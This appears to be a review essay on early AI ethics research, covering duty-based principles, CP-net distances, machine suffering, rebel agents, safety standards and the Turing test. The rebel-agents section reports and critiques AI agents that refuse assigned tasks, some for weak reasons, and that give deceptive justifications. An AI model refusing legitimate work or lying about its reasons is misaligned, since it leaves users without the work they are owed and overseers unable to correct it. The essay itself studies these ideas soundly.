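The Andersons accepted only labels that ethicists agree on. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) set out their method at the Austin workshop, and *A Value Driven Agent*, their San Francisco paper with Berenz, applied it to a robot. The method represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. These are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it.

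Their worked example is about when a car should take control from its driver. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicists prefer taking control, so the program stores the difference, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), as an example of a better action compared with a worse one, and the reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as a counterexample.

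The program, GenEth, begins with a principle that accepts every comparison, then tightens it until it rejects every counterexample and still accepts every correct example. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a duty or a finer scale that explains the difference. From six driving cases, GenEth derived a principle with five alternative clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, and under another, if it scores at least 1 higher on preventing collisions. Under a third, the action that keeps closer to the speed limit is preferable unless it is worse by more than 1 on preventing harm. This exception lets a driver speed to hospital with a passenger.

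Six cases are too few, and none of them sets the duty to avoid a collision against the duty to stay in the lane. If a car can avoid a crash only by leaving its lane, the collision clause ranks swerving above staying and the lane clause ranks staying above swerving, so the principle treats the two as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that the principle did not cover everything a driving system would need and expected further cases to refine it.

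Once there is a principle, the robot scores its available actions from its sensors and the instructions of an overseer, sorts them, and carries out one from the top group. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, slides from two months after the workshop, showed one such decision by a robot caring for an elderly patient. It had six possible actions and seven duties. Three duties scored 0 for every action, and the other four scored as follows:

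| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind about medicine | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chose to remind the patient. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so the principle must have ranked honouring a commitment above both staying ready and doing good, at least for scores of these sizes. The scores also change with time. In a scenario from the 2015 paper, a robot lets a resident postpone his medicine once, out of respect for his autonomy. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, preventing harm takes priority and the robot fetches a nurse.

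To test their principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the machine in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This figure overstates the machine's success, because 60% of the questions came from the cases used to derive the principles, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%. The Andersons thought they could raise agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. But that would also make the test easier, since it should partly check whether ethicists notice the same features unprompted.

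Hooker and Kim objected to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), a paper for the first AIES. They argued that irrelevant details sway moral intuitions and that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's. For the second claim they cited a review of whether ethicists live by their beliefs, and admitted in a footnote that this evidence is indirect. They proposed deriving rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons instead. For example, someone might steal a watch because it is easy to get away with. If everyone with the same reasons did the same, shops would lock their watches away, so the thief could not reasonably expect stealing to stay easy.

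Hooker and Kim also criticised how the Andersons represent autonomy. Suppose a company has an innocent manager jailed to raise its share price, which benefits 10,000 people. If each benefit counts as 1, they argued, the violation of her autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough with a single shareholder. This objection assumes that the machine adds up scores, which the Andersons' principles do not do. A clause can set a minimum score for autonomy, and no number of shareholders makes up for falling below it. Whether the machine learns such a clause depends on the cases it is given, so the criticism about intuitions is more serious.

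The Andersons and Berenz later installed their method in a simulated care robot and a physical one, and described the work in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018).

### Measuring preferences against an ethical ordering

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, observed that ethical theories and personal tastes both rank possible decisions, and suggested that one notation could therefore serve for both. They matched several candidate notations to ethical theories. Hard constraints, which an option either meets or fails, suit an ethics of duties. An action is permissible if it meets all the constraints and obligatory if it is the only one that does. Weighted constraints, where the machine minimises a total penalty, suit utilitarianism. With "fuzzy" constraints, an option is only as good as its worst component, so good marks elsewhere cannot offset one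 serious violation.

They proposed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, for theories that rank actions without numbers. A CP-net lists the features of a decision and which value of each is better, other things being equal. The preference can depend on other features, as in "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served". One option is better than another if a series of changes to one feature at a time, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. Some pairs are unranked because no such series connects them.

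Loreggia, Rossi and Venable wanted to judge a person's CP-net by its distance from a "moral CP-net", but they did not define the distance. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues defined it in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018) by counting the pairs of outcomes on which the two CP-nets' orderings disagree. In an invented example, a driver chooses a speed and a road, and always prefers fast to slow and the short road past a school to the long one. The moral CP-net prefers slow to fast. It prefers the short road when the car is slow, to save fuel, and the long road when the car is fast.

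| | Driver | Ethical ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, short road | best | worst |
| Fast, long road | middle, unranked against slow and short | third |
| Slow, short road | middle, unranked against fast and long | best |
| Slow, long road | worst | second |

The two orderings agree on one of the six pairs of outcomes, with both putting slow and short above slow and long, and they disagree on four. Only the ethical ordering ranks the sixth pair, which counts as a disagreement of at least 0.5 and less than 1. If it counts as 0.5, the total disagreement is 4.5 out of 6, a distance of 0.75.

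This direct count soon becomes impractical, because ten features with two values each give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs. The 2018 paper introduced two approximations that a computer can calculate from the preference statements alone. Their average error never exceeded 10% in the paper's experiments.

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, explained how a machine would use this distance. If it is below a threshold, the machine follows the person's preferences. Otherwise the machine goes down the person's ordering until it reaches a decision within a second threshold of the ethical one. If only the top half of the ethical ordering falls within that threshold, the driver in the example gets the short road at low speed.

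The distance gives every pair of outcomes the same weight, however terrible one of them is. Suppose that, with ten features, a person's preferences match the ethical ones except in a single combination of circumstances, where the person prefers killing someone to sparing them. By the formula in the 2018 paper, this difference can change as few as one pair in 523,776. The person's preferences would pass the first threshold. A hard constraint against killing would prevent this, so a designer would do better to combine the notations than to rely on distance alone.

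*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which following ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This is evidence that users of the method give up little of what they prefer, but it doesn't show whether the ethical ordering was a good one. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) extended the notation to duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to repair damage they should not have caused.

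### Explanations and disagreement

The Andersons' machine could explain its choices most fully, because it can show the clause that decided between two actions and the cases from which GenEth derived that clause. A CP-net can show the preference statement behind a choice, but not why anyone accepted that statement. Whether a trained classifier's choices can be explained depends on the type of classifier, and Conitzer and colleagues noted that theirs would have to be interpretable. All these explanations are limited to the features that people put in. The care robot could report that notifying the overseer scores −2 on autonomy, but a person would have to justify that score.

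The methods differ most when people disagree. The Duke group treated disagreement as a voting problem. The Andersons held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. Hooker and Kim replied that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons' rule depends heavily on what counts as consensus. At least one of their five ethicists disagreed with the machine on 11 of the 28 test dilemmas. They counted a majority as consensus, but if they had required unanimity, their rule would have barred the machine from deciding nearly 40% of the dilemmas they had chosen for it.

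Loreggia, Rossi and Venable needed a single moral CP-net to measure against but did not settle whose it should be. They mentioned a variant that assigns probabilities to several orderings, for a machine that is uncertain about what is moral. Rossi and Mattei listed the choice of principles as an open problem, along with differences between cultures and changes over time.

In 2017 Loreggia, Rossi and Venable were wary of having machines learn ethics from examples, because a machine might be unable to explain its decisions and the data might be biased. Their later work used learning much more. In *CPMETRIC* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distance between preferences. Rossi and Mattei described a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films a child may watch, and separately learns which films the child likes. The designer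 sets how far the parent's limits override the child's tastes.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), a larger team that included Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi, then studied when people think it acceptable to break a rule, using the norm against cutting in line. They built a graphical model of preferences inspired by the theory that people make moral judgements by both fast and slow thinking. The model predicted people's judgements better than standard machine learning methods did. This supports the 2017 idea that structured preferences can represent moral judgement, including judgements that depend on context. But the test measures only prediction, so a model can do well by reproducing people's judgements, including their mistaken ones.

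## Papers on AI suffering, refusal, safety standards, teaching and the Turing test

Sander Beckers, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, was worried about how people might treat a machine, whereas the Duke group, the Andersons and Loreggia's group all wanted machines to behave well toward people.

### Beckers on the suffering of machines

Beckers (2017), in *AAAI* (short for "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence"), concluded that humanity should not try to create an AI, meaning a conscious machine with at least human intelligence. The idea came from a conference on AI ethics at New York University, where several speakers had implied that such a machine might far surpass people in more than intelligence. Beckers was not convinced that this would happen, or even that the notion made sense, but wanted to see what followed if it was possible.

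The argument depends on the possibility of "supersuffering", which means more suffering than that of all the people alive today put together. Beckers counted anything with a probability above zero as possible, and argued in three steps that supersuffering is possible. People who try to build an AI may succeed. The AI may then have the capacity for supersuffering, since a machine made acutely sensitive to human pain could plausibly feel extreme pain of its own. And a being with a capacity may at some point exercise it.

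AI suffering could happen by accident. To check how an AI reacts to injury, programmers might simulate a million injuries in a fraction of a second with its pain set very low, but a simple bug could make the setting a thousand times too high. Or a machine that feels empathy by replicating any suffering it observes might go through the records of human history and replicate the suffering it finds there. Beckers also relied on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle that the length of an experience should be measured by how long it seems to whoever has it. By that measure, an AI on a fast computer could experience years of pain in a few seconds.

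One defence of building an AI anyway is that the benefits to people outweigh the risk. Beckers answered that an AI's suffering counts as much as a person's, and that

P(SS) × Suf >> E(HP)

P(SS) is the probability that an AI, once built, will supersuffer, Suf is the least suffering that counts as supersuffering, and E(HP) is the expected gain in human pleasure. This is the paper's Premise 5, which Beckers called almost a direct consequence of the earlier steps.

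Those steps don't support premise 5, because they show only that P(SS) is above zero. Suppose the expected gain to people is worth 1% of Suf. Premise 5 is then true only if P(SS) is well above 1%. If P(SS) is one in a million, the expected gain is 10,000 times as large as the expected suffering. Beckers argued that anyone who rejects the premise needs an implausibly precise estimate of the probability. But in this example a critic only has to show that the probability is below 1%. Beckers has to show that it is well above 1%, and he gave no lower limit. If nobody can estimate the probability at all, the premise is unsupported.

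Beckers could reply that the suffering might be vastly greater than the minimum, since developers would probably make many copies of an AI and one fault could affect them all. But then the size of the imagined disaster decides the question almost regardless of its probability. An optimist could argue in the same way that even a remote chance of an AI saving humanity from extinction would add enormously to E(HP). Beckers counted only the chance that an AI destroys or enslaves humanity, which lowers E(HP).

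Another defence of building AI is that everything humanity does might one day cause extreme suffering, and we accept this. Beckers replied that people are responsible for an outcome if they knew that their act might cause it and that some alternative certainly would not. Not building an AI is certain to prevent AI suffering, but no course of action is certain to prevent extreme human suffering in the distant future. This contrast depends on comparing one narrow kind of suffering with human suffering in general. Staying on Earth would certainly prevent settlers from suffering on Mars, but that does not make settling Mars a unique moral risk. By Beckers's own premise, abandoning AI research might also lead to extreme human suffering.

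The last defence is that an AI might instead enjoy "superpleasure". Beckers assumed that this is about as likely as supersuffering, but argued that causing suffering deserves more blame than causing the same amount of pleasure deserves praise, and that the difference grows with the amount. For example, it would be wrong to press a button that has an even chance of breaking a stranger's leg or healing someone else's broken one. If suffering counts double, superpleasure would have to be more than twice as likely as supersuffering to outweigh it. Beckers admitted that a strict utilitarian, who weighs pleasure and suffering equally, could reject this asymmetry, and that the argument would then fail.

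### Stay in the field or call for a ban

The conclusion applies to humanity as a whole, but Beckers ended the paper by arguing that an individual researcher may have the opposite duty. If humanity's chance of eventually building an AI does not depend on how many people work on it now, a researcher who leaves the field prevents nothing and loses any influence over how others build it. The researchers who care least about ethics are also the most likely to stay. On this argument, anyone who takes supersuffering seriously should keep working in AI and try to make supersuffering less likely.

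Beckers found the assumption plausible but did not defend it. It is more plausible for one researcher than for many, who might at least delay the result if they left together. It also gives every researcher who accepts the argument a reason to continue work that, by the same argument, humanity should stop.

Beckers's later version in *AAAI*, written at Utrecht University, omits the duty to stay and has a narrower target, *conscious* AI. In an explicitly conditional argument, Beckers says that anyone who believes both that an AI could become superintelligent and that it could suffer must give up one of these beliefs or advocate a ban. Beckers adds that supersuffering is easier to make sense of than superintelligence once there are many machines, because two identical machines need not be more intelligent than one, but if both are in pain there is clearly more pain. In a footnote, Beckers allows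 humanity to drop the ban if someone finds a method that is certain to avoid supersuffering.

The later version drops the formula, but it still compares an astronomical amount of possible suffering with the benefits to people without discounting the suffering for its improbability. It mentions the view that no amount of pleasure can outweigh pain above a certain intensity, which would make the discount unnecessary. But any child might one day feel such pain, so this view would seem to rule out having children too, and Beckers rejected that conclusion.

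In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a research programme on "model welfare", and in August it let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company said it was uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. Researchers still have no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer. Anthropic's policy is closer to Beckers's 2017 advice to keep building and try to reduce the risk than to the later call for a ban.

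### Agents that refuse

Alexandra Coman, Benjamin Johnson, Gordon Briggs and David Aha wanted machines that sometimes refuse, and their workshop paper offered a framework for AI "rebellion". In *The AI Rebellion*, a companion paper for the main AAAI conference, Aha and Coman (2017) defined rebel agents as AI agents that can object to or reject the goals and plans that others assign them, or challenge how others behave. The term also covers reluctance and protest, and a rebel agent normally cooperates with the person it sometimes opposes.

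Aha and Coman classified rebellion in three ways:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent expresses it | Explicit: it openly objects | Implicit: it gives an opinion that differs from the majority's |
| Whose behaviour is at issue | Inward-oriented: its own | Outward-oriented: someone else's |
| Who starts the exchange | Reactive: someone makes a request | Proactive: the agent raises a problem itself |

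For example, Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had designed a robot that refuses orders that would be unsafe to carry out. Its rebellion is inward-oriented and reactive, a combination Aha and Coman called non-compliance. They also divided an episode of rebellion into the build-up, the decision whether to rebel, the act itself, and the aftermath, when the agent may repeat its objection or try to restore trust.

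They thought refusal desirable when an order is unethical or unsafe, or would overload the agent's teammates. They also defended it for game characters, who are more believable if they have a will of their own, and for an agent that would learn nothing from a task. They considered an agent that protests on behalf of a human minority, too. Safety is a much stronger reason to refuse than a lack of anything to learn, because refusing an unsafe order protects someone. An agent that turns down tasks that would teach it nothing is no longer doing what its owner wants, and it is unclear why anyone would buy it.

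Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, drew a similar distinction. They were interested in robots that could replace guide dogs, which disobey to serve their handlers. In one of their examples, a powered wheelchair crossing a congested road slows down even though its user keeps pressing the accelerator. A rebel agent may have its own motives, which can even be hostile to its handler. Mirsky and Stone considered hostile motives completely unacceptable in a guide robot.

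Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, added "counternarrative intelligence", an agent's ability to justify its rebellion with a sincere or deceptive alternative account of events. An agent that could refuse an order and lie about its reasons would be hard to correct, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which gains by letting a person overrule it.

Aha later helped to test a simple version of refusal. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, simulated five drones on a 20-by-20 grid with ten "red zones" that the drones had standing instructions to avoid. A simulated user gave each drone a destination, and the zones could move at every time step. Some drones ignored the instructions, some gave up their task if the next step would break them, and others looked for a way around:

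| Type of drone | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instructions | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stops | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Finds a way around | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

Much of this result follows from the rules of the simulation. A cautious drone checks each step before taking it, and a zone never appears on top of a drone, so the cautious drones were almost certain to score zero. Each drone starts with 38 energy points. An ordinary step uses one point, but a step into or out of a zone uses 20, so entering and leaving one zone takes more than the whole supply, and a drone that flies straight through will rarely get much further. The experiment does show that replanning is much more useful than simply stopping.

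It is less clear that a drone taking a detour is rebelling, since it still goes where the user sent it. *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* (Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz, 2022) warns against confusing behaviour that merely fails to conform with true disobedience. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conceded that avoiding a red zone can be treated as an ordinary safety constraint. In their view, a drone would be rebelling if it concluded that it had to enter a zone to avoid a crash. Their program could not reason about such a case, because it picks arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. They left for future work other researchers' requirements that an agent explain its refusal, have defensible grounds for it and let the user override it. The override matters most for safety, since the agent's grounds may be mistaken.

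### Safety standards on the model of aerospace

In 2017, developers had no standard for deciding which refusals to build in or which tests to run first. Ozlati and Yampolskiy complained in *The formalization of ai risk management and safety standards* that work on AI risk was largely academic, although industry would probably do much of the development. Researchers had not turned their findings into practical guidelines for programmers and project managers.

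Ozlati and Yampolskiy wanted formal standards for managing the risks of AI development, modelled on those in aerospace and medical manufacturing. In those industries, specialised standards organisations develop, evaluate and formalise safety guidelines, then distribute them to companies. Ozlati and Yampolskiy proposed carrying out one AI risk assessment from start to finish to show that the approach works, but their paper did not contain a standard. They hoped the project would lay the groundwork for a standards organisation for AI. The comparison is limited because makers of aircraft and medical devices can learn from long records of failures, and no such record existed for the advanced systems that worried safety researchers.

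Eight years later, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, still found that AI companies' safety frameworks often lacked the rigour of other high-risk industries. They proposed their own, based on established risk management. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Ozlati and Yampolskiy had hoped the industry would have its own standards organisation for this work.

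### Teaching ethics through one decision

In *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, Judy Goldsmith and Emanuelle Burton (2017) argued that AI students should learn several kinds of ethical reasoning so that they can think through cases for themselves. The students will have to make moral choices about their careers and about the software they design. Goldsmith and Burton gave the example of deciding whether to sign an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, a choice many of their colleagues had recently faced. Researchers had decided differently, often because they started from different ideas of how to make an ethical decision.

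Goldsmith and Burton worked through the decision under three theories. Utilitarianism seeks the greatest good for the greatest number, which resembles how AI researchers program machines to maximise expected utility. But someone has to make moral choices before the calculation can begin, such as whose welfare counts and how much. A researcher must not favour her own country or profession, and has to decide how much the welfare of enemy soldiers matters. Goldsmith and Burton's longer version of the paper adds that people have never agreed on who counts as "everyone", and cites the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for including animals.

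Deontology judges an act by whether it follows a moral rule. A researcher who starts from the rule "do not kill" will probably sign, but he may refuse to sign if he accepts just war theory, which permits some wars under strict conditions, and expects AI weapons to kill fewer civilians. Another researcher might put her professional duties first and refuse because so much AI research depends on military money.

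Virtue ethics is concerned with character, so the researcher asks what sort of person he would become by signing. It is also concerned with the people who build the weapons. As they get used to the work, they may come to see killer robots as a normal solution to a problem.

The teaching method is to have students analyse the same decision under each theory. In *Ethics Panel*, slides for a panel two days after the workshop, Kuipers, Nourbhaksh and Goldsmith (2017) summed up the lesson as "Framing changes the question" and "Framing changes the answer". The open letter illustrates the first point better than the second, because each theory raises new considerations, but a researcher could use any of the theories to justify signing or not signing. The paper asserts that most AI practitioners think as utilitarians, mainly on the grounds that utilitarianism resembles their technical methods. It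 gives no evidence that students who take such a course make better decisions.

Two of the workshop's other organisers, Walsh and Benjamin Kuipers, joined the pair to write a practical guide for teachers, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017). It offered case studies and suggestions for adding ethics to a general AI course or teaching it separately. Goldsmith and Burton also taught with science fiction, and they and Nicholas Mattei wrote about one story for other teachers in *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.

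### A Turing test in which machines also judge

Walsh's own paper, *The Meta-Turing Test*, was about measuring progress in AI, one of the topics on the organisers' list. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge converses by text with unseen players and decides which of them are machines. Walsh (2017) objected that this rewards deception. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. It largely dodged their questions, for example by suggesting that a judge who asked whether its guinea pig was male or female should ask the guinea pig.

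In Walsh's version, the humans and machines all judge one another. To pass, a machine must consistently convince the humans that it is human and reliably spot the machines that the humans can spot. It does not have to detect a machine that fools the humans, because otherwise someone could make one program fail simply by replacing another with a better one.

The requirement to identify machines is meant to rule out evasive chatbots, which may pass as human but cannot tell who else is a machine. A program that only had to identify machines could give every player a fixed quiz. For instance, it could say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and ask what is too big. The best program in a 2016 contest answered 58% of such questions correctly, while people had scored 92% in an earlier experiment. But the program must also pass as human, and Walsh expected human players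 to notice anyone who quizzed them mechanically. Language models have since learned to answer these questions, so the quiz would no longer identify the best machines.

Walsh also proposed stricter conditions that could also apply to Turing's original test. Players should be college-educated adults or machines imitating them, which would have excluded Goostman. Conversations might last 30 minutes, and there should ideally be at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines. When judges compare one human with one machine, the machine should pass only if they pick it as the human half the time. Many people had taken the pass mark to be 30%, based on a prediction in Turing's paper.

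Machines have since exceeded Walsh's figure. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, but only 36% without one. This supports Walsh's complaint that the test rewards pretence. The conversations were much shorter than Walsh wanted, and the machines did not have to judge anyone.

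Requiring machines to judge may no longer make the test much harder. A machine has to identify only the machines that people can identify, so it has fewer to find as machines get better at passing for human, and none if every machine in the test fools the human judges. Walsh suggested that there was a case for never running the test again once a machine had passed it, because nobody could then claim to tell humans and machines apart reliably.
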